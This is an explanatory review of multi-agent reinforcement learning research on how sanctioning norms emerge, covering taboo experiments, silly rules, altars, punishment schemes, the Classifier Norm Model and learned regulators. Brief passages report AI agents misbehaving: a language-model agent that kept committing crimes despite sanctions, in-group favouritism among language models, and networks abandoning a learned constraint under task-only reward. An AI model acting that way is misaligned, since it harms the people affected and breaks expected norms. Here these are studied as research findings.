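To check what individual agents had learned, the researchers copied them at 20 points during training and switched off learning in the copies. They put each copy in an empty room with a single object, either a berry or another agent, and timed how long the copy took to eat the berry or zap the agent, up to 30 steps. Agents trained with the taboo came to avoid the pink berry, while those trained without it did not. The agents had never been in such a room, so they had learned to respond to the berry itself rather than to its usual surroundings.

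Populations that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth, with a correlation of −0.79 across the 15 populations. This fits the idea that enforcement teaches compliance but doesn't prove it, because the behaviors in a population affect one another, and some populations may have been faster to learn both punishment and compliance.

### A taboo on a harmless berry

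People also enforce rules that seem to protect nobody. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call these silly rules, but stress that they can matter a great deal to the people who follow them. Their example comes from ethnographers' accounts of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, and they use only dark feathers. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. One man made unusually long arrows with bright feathers, and the others mocked him. The mockery is the best evidence that the Awá have a rule about arrows, since people don't usually ridicule a neighbour for a slightly different technique.

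Köster and colleagues tested whether a taboo on a harmless food could be useful. They added a third condition, with another 15 populations, in which eating one particular harmless berry also marked an agent. The penalties and rewards for punishment were the same for both taboos, so agents could not use them to tell which rule mattered.

At first, the second taboo led to more offences and more punishment. Later, agents with two taboos ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with one, even though their world contained twice as many, and they spent less time poisoned. Their groups earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth of ten equal stages of training (roughly 300 million to 600 million steps), though the sixth-stage advantage was not significant after correcting for ten tests. The other stages showed no significant benefit, so the silly rule helped midway through learning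 but not once the population had learned to comply.

The researchers attribute this effect to practice at punishing. Chasing and zapping a marked agent works the same way whatever it has eaten, so agents can use what they learn from enforcing one taboo to enforce another. Compliance doesn't transfer like this, because an agent has to learn to recognise each forbidden berry. With two taboos there are more offenders to practise on, so the group gets good at punishing sooner, and its members then learn sooner to leave the pink berries alone. The single-object tests fit this explanation, as agents from the two-taboo condition were quicker to zap a marked agent and more reluctant to eat the pink berry.

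Because the experimenters decided which populations had the second taboo, the comparison is good evidence that the taboo caused the improvement. The evidence that it did so by giving agents practice at punishing is weaker. Among the populations with two taboos, the correlation between early punishment and later poisoning was −0.39, which could be due to chance (p = 0.15). These populations all punished a lot early on, so their punishment rates may have varied too little to reveal a link. A more direct test would give agents extra practice without an extra taboo, for example by adding scripted offenders.

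The silly rule also has drawbacks. The group loses 20 points whenever an agent correctly punishes another for eating the harmless berry, and this punishment does not directly prevent poisoning. Agents also give up a source of food. This matters little when there are 23 other kinds of berry and plenty of each, but the result could be different if the forbidden berry were a large part of the diet.

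### Silly rules as evidence about the group

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already proposed a different explanation, which they call legibility. A silly rule gives group members more chances to see whether others are willing to enforce rules.

Each interaction in the model involves a potential victim, a bystander and an outsider who may break a rule. Some group members are punishers, who always punish violations when they are the bystander, and the rest never punish. The outsider obeys only if the bystander is a punisher. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 point if the outsider obeys and loses 1 otherwise. Under a silly rule, the victim gets 0 either way. Punishers give up a small amount c in every interaction to signal that they will punish. Before each interaction, any member can leave the group permanently and receive 0 from then on.

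Members know all the rules from the start, but they don't know what fraction of the group are punishers. They estimate this fraction as

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

where α and β are the numbers of punishers and non-punishers they have seen, added to starting values that represent their earlier beliefs. If signalling is free, staying is worthwhile only when more than half the group are punishers. Suppose two members both estimate 60%, but one has starting values of 30 and 20 and the other has 1.2 and 0.8. After seeing a single non-punisher, the first lowers its estimate to 59%, and the second lowers its estimate to 40%. The second may now leave a perfectly good group.

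Silly rules reduce this danger because the model adds silly interactions without removing any important ones. If d is the fraction of interactions that involve silly rules, a member has 1/(1 − d) interactions for each important one. When d is 0.9, it sees ten bystanders for each time it risks a real loss. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers adjust the discount factor from γ to

$$\gamma_d = 1-(1-d)(1-\gamma)$$

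so that the expected value of future important interactions stays the same for every d. With γ at 0.99 and d at 0.9, the adjusted discount factor is 0.999.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if signalling is free, the value of perfect information falls to zero as d approaches 1. In that limit, uncertainty about the group is harmless, because a member would gain nothing on average from being told the true fraction of punishers. The proof considers a member who watches 1/√(1 − d) interactions and then decides whether to stay. If d is 0.9999, the member watches 100 interactions, of which only 0.01 on average are important, so it learns a lot about the group at very little risk.

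Once signalling has a cost, too many silly rules can make a group collapse. Suppose 60% of members are punishers. A victim under an important rule then gains 0.2 on average, and each member is the victim half the time, so membership is worth 0.1 per important interaction. Over the same period, a punisher spends c/(1 − d) on signals. If c is 0.02, punishers lose more than they gain once more than 80% of interactions are silly. Consistent with this estimate, simulated groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly at that cost, while those with the fewest kept their members.

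The benefit appeared when signals placed little burden on members and members were unsure of one another. The researchers simulated groups of 100 members, 60% of them punishers, in which members had only the weak starting values of 1.2 and 0.8. When nine in ten interactions were silly, about three-quarters of the groups still existed after each member had had about 250 important interactions, with an average of about 50 members left. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before stabilising. When only 40% were punishers, so that members were worse off for belonging, groups with many silly rules broke up faster. The researchers count this as an advantage too, because members found out sooner that they should leave.

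The two explanations are compatible, but they apply to different kinds of ignorance. Members in the legibility model can already punish perfectly but need to learn about one another. The foraging agents have no membership decision to make, but they lack skill. If a silly rule helps mainly by giving agents practice, it should stop being useful once everyone can punish well, which fits the fading advantage in the foraging game. If it helps mainly through legibility, it should become useful again whenever members have new reason to doubt one another, such as when many strangers arrive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise the possibility that self-driving cars could be such strangers. If many of them ignored silly rules, human drivers would have fewer chances to see whether others still cared about rules in general.

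The two papers also define "important rule" differently. For Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a rule is important only if one agent's compliance directly benefits another. Avoiding a poisonous berry benefits only the agent that avoids it, so by this definition both taboos in the foraging game are silly. Dasgupta and Musolesi make the related criticism that the game contains no conflict between an agent's interests and the group's.

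### Putting the rule on display

The foraging agents can see who has broken a rule but cannot see the rule. In the workshop paper *Altared Environments*, Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues (2024) made the rule visible by adding a classification institution to the world as an "altar", a 3-by-3 patch in the centre of the map that shows the approved berry colour. When an agent steps on the altar, the display is copied into a memory slot that the agent can observe. In NormGym, Li and colleagues instead hide the rule.

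The game is again Allelopathic Harvest with 16 agents and three colours, and the altar always shows red. This favours the half of the agents that prefer red, but the half that prefer green can benefit too. An agent that prefers green earns an average of 1.33 points per berry in an evenly mixed orchard and only 1 in an all-red orchard. But berries ripen three times as fast in the all-red orchard, so with an equal share of the harvest the agent earns more than twice as much there.

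Agents' own colours again give away rule-breakers and free-riders, and a zap always costs the target 10 points. The researchers compared three sets of rules for the agent that fires:

- With free sanctioning, it neither gains nor loses anything.
- With a hidden rule, it gains a net 10 points for zapping an agent of any colour except red, and loses 10 for zapping a red one.
- With the altar, the payoffs are the same as with the hidden rule, but agents can also see the approved colour.

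The agents with free sanctioning never agreed on a colour. With both the hidden rule and the altar, more than 95% of the berries ended up one colour. Rewarding correct punishment was therefore enough to make the orchard nearly uniform, even when the rule was hidden.

Populations with the altar still had a more uniform orchard at each stage of training shown and earned more overall. Halfway through an episode, most of their agents were red, whereas several agents under the hidden rule were still free-riding or planting other colours. Correct sanctions also kept increasing with the altar, while agents under the hidden rule largely stopped punishing. Even a full orchard needs enforcement, because agents may stop planting once the work seems done.

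Punishment kept rising as behaviour improved, whereas in the foraging game it declined when offenders became scarce. The colouring rule probably explains the difference. Even an obedient agent may turn grey when it eats, and until it plants again others can earn 10 points by zapping it, so there is always someone to punish.

The comparison of earnings includes what agents lost when they were punished, but not what they gained or lost by punishing others. Köster and colleagues counted both. In the altar game, an agent that punishes correctly gains, on net, as much as its target loses. The group therefore loses nothing overall, but only because the environment adds 20 points each time.

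The experiment also can't show that the agents learned to consult the altar, because the approved colour was red throughout. An agent could do equally well by ignoring the display and learning to punish anyone who isn't red. The altar may have made this fixed rule easier to learn in some other way. A better test would be to change the colour on the altar and see whether trained agents changed whom they punished. Trivedi and colleagues leave changing rules and conflicting altars to future work. An agent facing several institutions would need to recognise which of them guide a population's behaviour, an ability that *Normative Modules* (2024) includes in its definition of normative competence.

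### Punishing partners and punishing strangers

In the studies described so far, any agent could punish any other within reach. Dasgupta and Musolesi compared direct punishment, in which agents punish their own partners, with third-party punishment, in which an agent punishes someone from an encounter it was not part of. Their agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the same partner and decide after each round whether to punish. The environment again defines the norm, since only punishing a defector counts as just.

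Each agent also has a public reputation score. Cooperating adds 1, defecting subtracts 1, punishing a defector adds 2, and punishing a cooperator subtracts 3. In some experiments, agents can use these scores to choose their partners. The main experiments use populations of five agents, but populations of up to 30 give similar results.

In the main experiments, an agent earned a net 2 points for punishing a defector and lost 10 for punishing a cooperator. The punished agent lost 3 points in either case. All the populations learned to cooperate, but in different ways. With direct punishment, agents at first often punished cooperators, and defection remained common. After about 140 episodes, they began to learn that punishing defectors earned points, and cooperation rose rapidly around episode 350. By then they almost never punished a cooperator.

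With third-party punishment, a larger share of early punishment fell on defectors, so cooperation rose sooner and reached a higher level. Yet these agents never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that defectors disappeared before everyone had learned whom to punish. The foraging game had the same problem, since agents need offenders to learn from and a group that improves quickly soon has few left.

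Populations that used both kinds of punishment cooperated the most and learned to do so fastest, but they earned the least because they had twice as many opportunities to punish unjustly. Populations that combined direct punishment with partner choice earned the most, even though about a tenth of their agents still defected. More cooperation is not always better for the group if it requires a lot of wasteful punishment.

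Every population learned to use reputation to choose cooperators as partners. But when agents could also see reputations while deciding whether to punish, defection became widespread, whichever kind of punishment was available. When the researchers removed punishment and partner choice, leaving only reputation and memories of past encounters, every agent ended up defecting.

### If the environment stopped paying

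These experiments all depend on the points attached to punishment:

| Experiment | Punisher's net payoff, correct target | Punisher's net payoff, wrong target | Target's loss | Group total, correct target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Köster and colleagues | +15 | −20 | 35 | −20 |
| Trivedi and colleagues, hidden rule or altar | +10 | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Dasgupta and Musolesi, profitable punishment | +2 | −10 | 3 | −1 |
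| Dasgupta and Musolesi, costly punishment | −3 | −10 | 3 | −6 |

The last row comes closest to a direct test. Dasgupta and Musolesi reduced the reward for just punishment so that the punisher lost 3 points instead of gaining 2. No population learned to punish or to cooperate. The benefits of a good reputation did not make up for the reduced reward, even when agents chose their partners by reputation. This may be partly because those benefits take time to arrive, and with a discount factor of 0.9, the agents valued a benefit ten decisions away at only about a third of its full value.

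This shows that enforcement did not start without a reward. The scoring in the foraging game suggests that it would not last long if the reward were removed, either. An agent would then lose 20 points for zapping a marked agent, the same as for zapping an innocent one, which agents learned very early to stop doing. Compliance would probably last somewhat longer. Offences are rare late in training, so agents might keep avoiding pink berries for a while after enforcement stopped. But eventually an agent would eat one, gain 4 points and receive no penalty. The berries would still be poisonous, but populations without a taboo never learned to avoid them from the poison alone.

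Removing the penalty for punishing others isn't enough either. Agents in the altar study's free-sanctioning condition still failed to settle on a colour, since they had no way to tell whom to punish.

Agents might have a reason to punish if they had a stake in the result. *Emergence of Punishment in Social Dilemma with Environmental Feedback* models the evolution of third parties whose payoffs depend partly on how cooperative everyone else is. Punishment can emerge in this model without any other reward. It can also disappear, and the population may cycle or end up in different states depending on where it starts. Agents in the foraging game have no such stake, because food is plentiful and one agent's poisoning doesn't hurt another. When 16 agents share an orchard equally, each has only a small stake. An agent that loses 10 points by punishing would need to increase the total harvest by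 160 points to make up the loss.

Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they gave their agents a "hefty reward" for punishing and did not show how such a reward could arise. They expect that if the environment also marked agents who failed to punish, others would learn to punish them too. The reward would still come from the environment, but for a different kind of punishment. Another possibility, which they take from the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd, is a slight tendency to punish whatever others punish, combined with punishment for those who don't join in. Some of the reward would then be internal to the agents, but they would still have to work out what their group disapproves of.

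## Agents that learn what their group disapproves of

Henrich and Boyd's suggestion requires agents that can learn what their group punishes and have an incentive to punish the same things. Vinitsky and colleagues built such agents in a design they call the Classifier Norm Model (preprint 2021, journal version 2023). Unlike the foraging game, where a hidden rule fixed which berries were taboo, this model has no norm set in advance. Each agent learns the norm and its task policy together, and what the group happens to punish early on shapes the norm.

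The design also needs less shared information than most earlier methods. Those that reliably got selfish learners to cooperate usually let every agent see the others' rewards, as the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues do. That is a problem for driverless cars from competing companies, because a company may treat its reward function as a trade secret or may have built it from private user data. Human drivers cannot broadcast their rewards at all, but they can express disapproval by honking or leaving a one-star review, and machines could use the same channels.

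### A public record of punishments

The formal setting is a Markov game with public sanctions, which adds one shared observation to an ordinary Markov game. A sanctioning opportunity exists whenever agent *i* could punish agent *j* with its next action, which in these games means that *j* is within range of *i*'s beam. If *i* zaps *j*, that is a disapproval event. If *i* does anything else, it is an approval event. After each step, every agent receives the set

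$$\mathcal{B} = \{(i, j, c, z)\}$$

with one entry for each opportunity in the previous step. Here z is 1 for disapproval and 0 for approval, and c is the context, meaning what *i* had observed when it made its choice.

In principle, the context could be *i*'s entire history, but the experiments use a single image. This is enough because an agent's colour shows what it has recently done. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to disapproving of a child with chocolate all over its face without having seen the child take the cookie.

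"Approval" here means only that an agent did not zap another agent in range, even if it was busy eating or had not yet learned to aim. Any zap counts as disapproval, even if the agent zapped a rival to reach a berry first. Because the record doesn't include motives, the method works only if a pattern is still visible among the zaps unrelated to conduct.

### One training step

Each agent has two separate neural networks, a classifier and a policy network. The classifier takes an image and estimates the probability that an agent in that situation would punish. The policy network chooses actions and has a memory of earlier steps. Agents don't share networks, so sixteen agents train sixteen classifiers, all from the same public record.

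Training uses segments of 100 steps. The agent first updates its classifier. It gathers the sanctioning opportunities from the segment, up to 1,600 with sixteen agents, and draws a random sample of 32 punishments and 1,024 non-punishments. It then adjusts the classifier to reduce the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{32}\sum_{\text{punished}} \log \Psi(c) \;-\; \frac{1}{1024}\sum_{\text{not punished}} \log\big(1-\Psi(c)\big)$$

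where Ψ(c) is the estimated probability of punishment in context c. Confident mistakes cost the most. If a punishment occurred, an estimate of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the average for punishments, and an estimate of 0.1 adds 2.30. Because each sum is divided by its own sample size, punishments count as much as non-punishments even though they are much rarer.

Next, the agent adds a pseudoreward to the rewards it collected during the segment:

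$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if it punished and } \Psi \ge 0.5 \\ -\beta & \text{if it punished and } \Psi < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if it did not punish} \end{cases}$$

In Allelopathic Harvest, α is 0.2 and β is 0.4, and in the two-pollutant version of Clean Up, they are 1 and 2. Because β is twice α in both, an agent that zapped at random would gain pseudoreward on average only if the classifier labeled more than two-thirds of its targets as offenders. An agent that ignores an offender loses no pseudoreward but misses the chance to gain α.

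Finally, the agent updates its policy to increase the sum of its ordinary rewards and pseudorewards. The policy network receives the classifier's output as an extra input, 1 for disapproval and 0 for approval, so it does not have to learn the norm again from the image. A "stop-gradient" operation prevents this update from altering the classifier. Without it, training the policy could push the classifier towards whatever outputs were most useful for collecting berries. The classifier therefore learns only from the public record, and the policy can influence it only through what agents do to one another.

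An agent learns to comply because other agents zap it when it doesn't, and it then loses time and, on the second hit, 10 points. The pseudoreward does not reward good behaviour.

The size of β determines whether an agent will go against the group for personal gain. Suppose an agent in Clean Up could win an apple, worth 1 point, by zapping a rival whose conduct the classifier labels as approved. In one experiment, Vinitsky and colleagues set both pseudorewards to 0.9, so the agent would still gain 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points. With the usual β of 2, it would lose 1 point. In Allelopathic Harvest, the usual β of 0.4 is too small to prevent this kind of zapping. An agent that wins a berry this way gains 0.6 points, or 1.6 if the berry is its favourite colour.

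### How a weak pattern becomes a norm

Suppose that early in training, half the agents are grey, half are red, and all act almost at random. Agents take 4% of their chances to zap a grey neighbour and 2% of their chances to zap a red one. Both colours almost always go unpunished, so one might expect the classifier to approve of both.

The loss weights punishments and non-punishments equally, so the classifier compares a colour's share of the punishments with its share of the non-punishments. Grey agents receive two-thirds of the punishments but slightly less than half of the non-punishments, so the best estimate for grey is 0.67/(0.67 + 0.49), or about 0.57. For red it is about 0.40. Grey is above the 0.5 threshold and red is below it. In effect, the classifier classifies as disapproved whatever the group punishes more than average. Without the weighting, the estimates would be 0.04 and 0.02,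 and no agent would ever earn α for punishing anyone.

Every agent now gains 0.2 for zapping a grey neighbour and loses 0.4 for zapping a red one, so the gap between how often grey and red agents are punished widens. This strengthens the pattern in the next segments of the record, and the classifiers become more confident. Meanwhile, agents that spend a lot of time grey get zapped more often and learn to plant. If the group also zaps green agents slightly more than red ones, planting red becomes the safest choice. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. It can address both obstacles to cooperation, because punishing grey agents discourages free-riding and punishing minority colours gets the workers to agree on a job.

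The first pattern may not be pure chance. The classifiers predicted punishment well from a single image, which the researchers take as a sign that agents were following a simple rule, such as zapping anyone who might compete for a visible berry. Grey agents have just eaten, so they are probably often near berries. If so, a norm against free-riding could develop from competition over food.

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) describes a similar effect among language models, without any punishment. Agents from different groups divided points between members of their own group and outsiders. One model always split the points evenly when it played with others, but its favouritism score rose to 5.6 when it was given a made-up history in which each group favoured its own members. The score was 5.0 when the history contained only other agents' choices and 0.2 when it contained only the model's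 own. The model's fairness in live play had been self-fulfilling, because it opened every game with an even split and then observed even splitting as the norm.

### Results in the two games

Vinitsky and colleagues compared groups of agents that used the model with groups of otherwise similar agents that had no motive to punish in line with their group. They ran 20 trials of Allelopathic Harvest and 10 of Clean Up.

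The trained classifiers predicted punishment with a balanced accuracy above 0.9. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on punishments and on non-punishments, so a classifier that always predicted "no punishment" would be right most of the time but score only 0.5. The classifiers also became accurate sooner when the pseudorewards were switched on than when they were trained without them, partly because agents that earn points for following the classifier become easier to predict.

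In Allelopathic Harvest, the researchers measured the share of berry sites held by the most common of the three colours, which cannot be lower than a third. With the model, the average share rose above 50% and the group's total reward increased. If one colour holds half the sites and the other two a quarter each, the orchard produces only about an eighth more berries than an even mix. But the runs varied widely, and some came close to a single colour. Most of the change in planting happened in the first 100 million steps of training. After that, a few runs shifted slightly and one fell back into complete free-riding.

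In Clean Up, groups using the model concentrated on one of the two pollutants, and their total reward rose substantially.

These totals include what agents lost by being zapped but exclude the pseudorewards, so the improvement isn't just the designers' bonus for punishing. Less fighting doesn't explain it either. Agents zapped one another about as often as before in Allelopathic Harvest and more often in Clean Up, but their choice of targets changed.

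Counting zaps by colour would not show this, because a common colour attracts more zaps simply by being common. Suppose 80% of agents are red and receive 60% of the zaps, while the 20% that are grey receive 40%. Red agents receive more zaps in total, but each grey agent is about 2.7 times as likely to be hit. The researchers therefore estimated an agent's chance of being zapped given its colour. In Allelopathic Harvest, they compared agents that had planted the dominant colour with grey agents and with agents that had planted the second most common colour. Departing from the dominant colour in either way raised an agent's chance of being zapped by more with the model than without it, which gave agents a reason to start planting and to plant the same colour as everyone else.

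No independent team seems to have published a replication of these results. *Meltingpot initial trials*, an unfinished online project, reimplemented the model in Allelopathic Harvest with a different learning algorithm, but its write-up stops before discussing how the model performed.

### An orchard of blue berries

Some groups in Allelopathic Harvest settled on blue, the colour that no agent prefers. If agents happen to plant a lot of blue early on and to punish free-riders, the classifiers learn to label blue agents as approved, and other agents then follow the group until it settles on blue.

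A blue norm is better than no norm because, as in the altar game, a single-colour orchard ripens fast enough to benefit even agents that prefer another colour. An all-red orchard would be better still. The eight agents that prefer red would earn twice as much as they do with blue, and the other eight would earn the same. A change to green would likewise benefit eight agents and leave the others no worse off.

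Switching the orchard from blue to red is difficult. When the orchard is half blue and half red, berries ripen half as fast as in a single-colour orchard. Agents that prefer red would then earn about three-quarters of what they earned with blue, and the rest would earn half. An agent that began the change would also turn red, and its neighbours would zap it.

The blue runs help test whether these groups really have a norm, because the agents' tastes cannot explain why a group ends up with blue. When a group ends up with red, the agents that like red may simply have outworked the others. The growth rule can explain why an orchard stays blue, since it makes any single colour hard to leave. Köster and colleagues' agents left an all-yellow orchard alone even without a classifier. The rule is less able to explain how groups reached blue from an even mix, where one more berry of any colour makes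 almost no difference.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* defines behaviour as normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. A pattern is conventional if people reproduce it because of precedent. The blue groups fit this definition well because agents earn α for punishing what others have already punished. They also meet most of Hadfield and Weingast's requirements, since the group has a common classification and behaviour largely follows it, but they lack a public statement of the rule. Each agent has its own copy, and the copies agree only because they come from the same data.

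The blue norm affects everyone's welfare, so it isn't a silly rule. It is closer to an inefficient custom that is still better than having none. Vinitsky and colleagues see this as realistic, and acknowledge that in some games the model might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms. Agents learn which behaviour the group punishes, without comparing that norm with others that might leave the group better off.

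### Removing parts of the design

The researchers tested three changes to the model in Clean Up, with ten runs each. They chose this game because it has fewer agents and runs faster.

Setting both pseudorewards to 0.9 reduced the group's total reward slightly, but it remained above that of ordinary agents. The model therefore does not depend on penalising wrongful punishment twice as heavily as it rewards rightful punishment. In preliminary tuning, the researchers tried only a few other values, all with the two-to-one ratio.

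In another test, each agent learned only from the sanctions it saw directly. These groups also did better than ordinary agents but worse than groups with the full public record. The researchers suggest that each classifier had too few examples and learned a noisier norm. Another likely reason is that agents no longer learned from the same examples, so their classifiers could disagree. Some neighbours might then punish an agent for doing something, while others would punish it for stopping.

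The third change, letting the classifier learn throughout training, was the most damaging. In the standard design, the researchers set the classifier's learning rate to zero partway through, after 50 million steps in Clean Up. For Allelopathic Harvest, the main text also gives 50 million steps, but the appendix gives 100 million. Without this freeze, the group's reward rose sharply early in training and then quickly fell.

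### Why the classifier has to stop learning

Vinitsky and colleagues could not establish why this happens, but they offer two explanations. The first is that learning agents keep exploring by taking random actions, so they sometimes zap cooperators. Once free-riders become rare, cooperators receive most of the remaining zaps, and the classifier may learn that cooperators are the ones to punish.

The weighting of the loss makes this easier. If every agent is red, red agents account for all the punishments and all the non-punishments. The best estimate for red is then 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, however few punishments there are, and 0.5 is just high enough to count as disapproval. Real images contain more than an agent's colour, but the classifier no longer has the contrast with other colours that kept red below the threshold. Small fluctuations could then lead agents to earn α for zapping others that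 follow the norm.

The second explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which the classifier loses its ability to classify free-riders once it no longer trains on examples of them. When an agent starts free-riding again, the others may no longer punish it.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) shows how quickly a learned constraint can disappear. Its networks learned the constraint through socialisation, then trained in a sandbox that rewarded only task completion. Networks that kept replaying their earlier experience broke the constraint about 12% of the time after roughly 21 encounters with each situation. Those without replay broke it more than 99% of the time within five encounters, at all four learning rates tested. The parallel with a norm classifier is imperfect, because the sandbox rewarded these networks for doing what they had learned to avoid, whereas the classifier only stops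 encountering offences.

Still, it suggests an alternative to freezing. Agents could store old sanctioning events and mix them with new ones during training. Old examples of punished free-riders would help the classifier continue to recognise free-riding and would restore the contrast that keeps cooperators below the threshold. But a long memory would make the norm slower to change when the group had good reason to change it.

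Researchers could test which explanation is right by leaving exploratory zaps out of the public record while the classifier keeps learning. If cooperation still decayed, forgetting would be the more likely cause.

Freezing the classifier also undermines the continuous learning that Vinitsky and colleagues want, with no division between training and use. They suggest that cars could consult databases of sanctions to adapt to the driving customs of different cities, which a car with a frozen classifier could not do. Somebody also has to choose when to freeze. The researchers chose the point by running a trial without freezing and noting when balanced accuracy passed 0.9, which would be difficult with cars already on the road.

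### What the designers still supply

The designers decide much of what the norm can be about, even though nobody writes it. Agents in Allelopathic Harvest come in four colours, and the classifier sees one image at a time. If norms depended only on colour, there would be just sixteen possible norms, one for each set of disapproved colours. The classifier couldn't learn a rule against jumping a queue, because a single image of someone at the front doesn't show how they got there. The researchers propose using short video clips instead.

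The rules that set an agent's colour involve judgements about conduct. An agent that eats a berry turns grey with a probability equal to the share of sites not held by the dominant colour, so in an orchard that is 90% red, it turns grey only one time in ten. In Clean Up, an agent can eat 20 apples without cleaning and turns grey on the 21st. The designers therefore chose when an agent counts as a free-rider rather than a worker taking a break, and left the group to decide only whether to punish it.

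The Classifier Norm Model doesn't require sanctions to be public, since it still helped when agents learned only from what they saw. A public record raises privacy concerns because it includes images from every potential punisher's point of view. It could also mislead agents if people who refuse to share their data punish different things from people who agree. Agents also have to be able to learn from the record. The Classifier Norm Model trains directly on sanctions against others, but Li and colleagues found that language models in NormGym made poor use of them and relied mainly on being sanctioned themselves.

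The most questionable part of the design is the built-in motive to punish with the group. In Clean Up, an agent gets as much reward for one approved zap as for an apple, so the motive is much stronger than the slight tendency Henrich and Boyd had in mind. A company that wanted its agent to earn as much as possible would have reason to remove the pseudoreward, so that the agent never gave up apples to punish anyone, and leave enforcement to its competitors' agents. The second-order free-rider problem would then reappear among designers. The main experiments did not test this, because all the agents in a group had the same motive. A natural next step would be to mix in agents without the motive and find out how many a group can include before the norm collapses.

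*Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) does not use such a motive. Its algorithm, COOPER, trains each agent's policy together with a module that assigns reputations to others, without preset rules or additional reward terms. Agents adapted to existing reputation norms and also developed cooperative norms of their own. These norms concern whom an agent should think well of, so the result doesn't show that costly punishment would emerge in the same way.

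Four of the six people who created the Classifier Norm Model later co-wrote a broader critique of this kind of theory. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) list the model among those that depend on rewards and costs chosen by the modeller, where small changes in the order of the numbers can change the results dramatically. They propose that people instead act by completing patterns, much as language models do, to answer questions such as what a person like them does in a situation like this. Their account needs no reward, but its agents must start with a culture. The Classifier Norm Model needs rewards, but its agents start with no culture, and the experiment shows a norm forming from nothing.

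Reward-based models are designed so that disapproval lowers an agent's reward and the agent learns to avoid it. Language-model agents may respond differently. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which a simulated society of such agents imposed 57 sanctions, 54 of them on one agent, Anchor, which kept committing crimes. Across all sanctioned agents, the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Anchor's instructions told it to create conflict, and it treated being reported as more conflict. The sanctions did not change those instructions, and Anchor had no learning algorithm to turn a penalty into a different policy.

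*Altared Environments* raises a different objection to the Classifier Norm Model. It groups the model with methods that change what individual agents want, and argues that human societies became cooperative by coordinating their sanctions through shared institutions. Through an institution, a community can announce a new rule without waiting for a new pattern of punishment to build up.

*Normative Modules* combines the two ideas in a simulated farm where language-model agents harvest five kinds of fruit and criticise one another's choices. Several institutions each recommend different crops, but the established agents follow only one and criticise according to its rules. A newcomer with an added module uses this criticism to learn which institution the group follows. It generally kept to that institution's rules more closely than an agent without the module. The newcomer needs sanctions only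 to identify the institution and can then look up its rules, whereas the Classifier Norm Model would have to learn from sanctions which crops were acceptable, and learn again if the rules changed.

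## Regulators that learn which rules to impose

In the work described so far, either the designer wrote the rules or they emerged from the agents' behavior. A regulator is a separate learner that sets rules or penalties for the other agents and is rewarded according to how well the whole group does. It changes the rewards for the agents' actions, whereas the supervisors described earlier advise agents on which actions have worked well.

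### Leader and followers

The regulator faces a two-level problem. It is the leader, and it picks the rule parameters x, such as a harvest limit and a fine. The other agents are the followers, and they learn whatever policies serve them best under x. The leader wants the x that gives the best collective score once the followers have responded:

$$\max_x \; F\big(x, \pi^*(x)\big), \quad \text{where each } \pi^*_i(x) \text{ maximises } V^i\big(x;\, \pi_i, \pi^*_{-i}(x)\big)$$

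Here F is the collective score, and $V^i$ is agent *i*'s expected discounted reward under rule x when the other agents follow their learned policies.

A change in x affects F directly, since a larger fine takes more from anyone who pays it. It also affects F indirectly, because the agents start to behave differently. The chain rule separates the two effects:

$$\frac{dF}{dx} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial \pi}\cdot\frac{d\pi^*}{dx}$$

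The last term, how far behaviour shifts when the rule shifts, is the difficult one. *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity* (Yang, Gao and Yuan, 2025) derives an exact expression for it for one follower, a finite number of states and a rule that acts through the follower's reward. The follower also receives a small reward for acting at random, which guarantees that it has only one best policy for each x. There is no such guarantee with several followers. A population might obey a harvest limit or race to empty the pool under the same limit, so a rule may not have a single score.

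The leader can solve the lower level fully by fixing a rule, training the agents until they stop improving, recording the score and moving on to the next rule. This is accurate but slow. If the agents need a million steps to settle, comparing a thousand rules takes a billion. With alternating updates, the agents take a few learning steps, the leader adjusts the rule, and the agents continue learning from where they were. Yang, Gao and Yuan prove that, in their single-follower setting, a fixed number of learning steps between adjustments can be enough for any desired precision, provided the algorithm knows how the environment works. The follower keeps what it learned under the previous rule, so it needs little further learning after a small change.

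### When a penalty deters

Suppose an agent gains 2 points by breaking a harvest limit, and the regulator detects a quarter of violations. If the penalty is P, breaking the limit changes the agent's expected reward by 2 − P/4, so only a penalty above 8 deters violations. With a penalty of 4, twice the gain, violators would still come out 1 point ahead on average.

A regulator that learns by small adjustments can get stuck here. If it raises the penalty from 3 to 4, the agents keep breaking the limit and lose more in fines. A regulator scored on what agents earn after fines would see its score fall and lower the penalty, so it would never reach the level above 8 at which the agents would obey. In practice, learning agents make mistakes and change their behavior less abruptly, which gives the regulator some sign that it is approaching that level.

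### Changing the rule too soon

The timing of rule changes can also mislead a regulator. For example, five agents might share a pool that regrows by at most 50 units a day, enough for 10 units each. They have learned to take 6 units each a day under a limit of 6. The regulator changes the limit every week, and the agents need about a week to adjust.

In the first week, the regulator raises the limit to 14. The agents have not yet adapted and still take 6, so the pool stays healthy. In the second week, the regulator returns the limit to 6, but by now the agents have learned to take 14. They take 70 units a day, and the pool shrinks. Because the pool was healthy under the loose limit and shrank under the strict one, the regulator wrongly learns that the loose limit is better for the pool.

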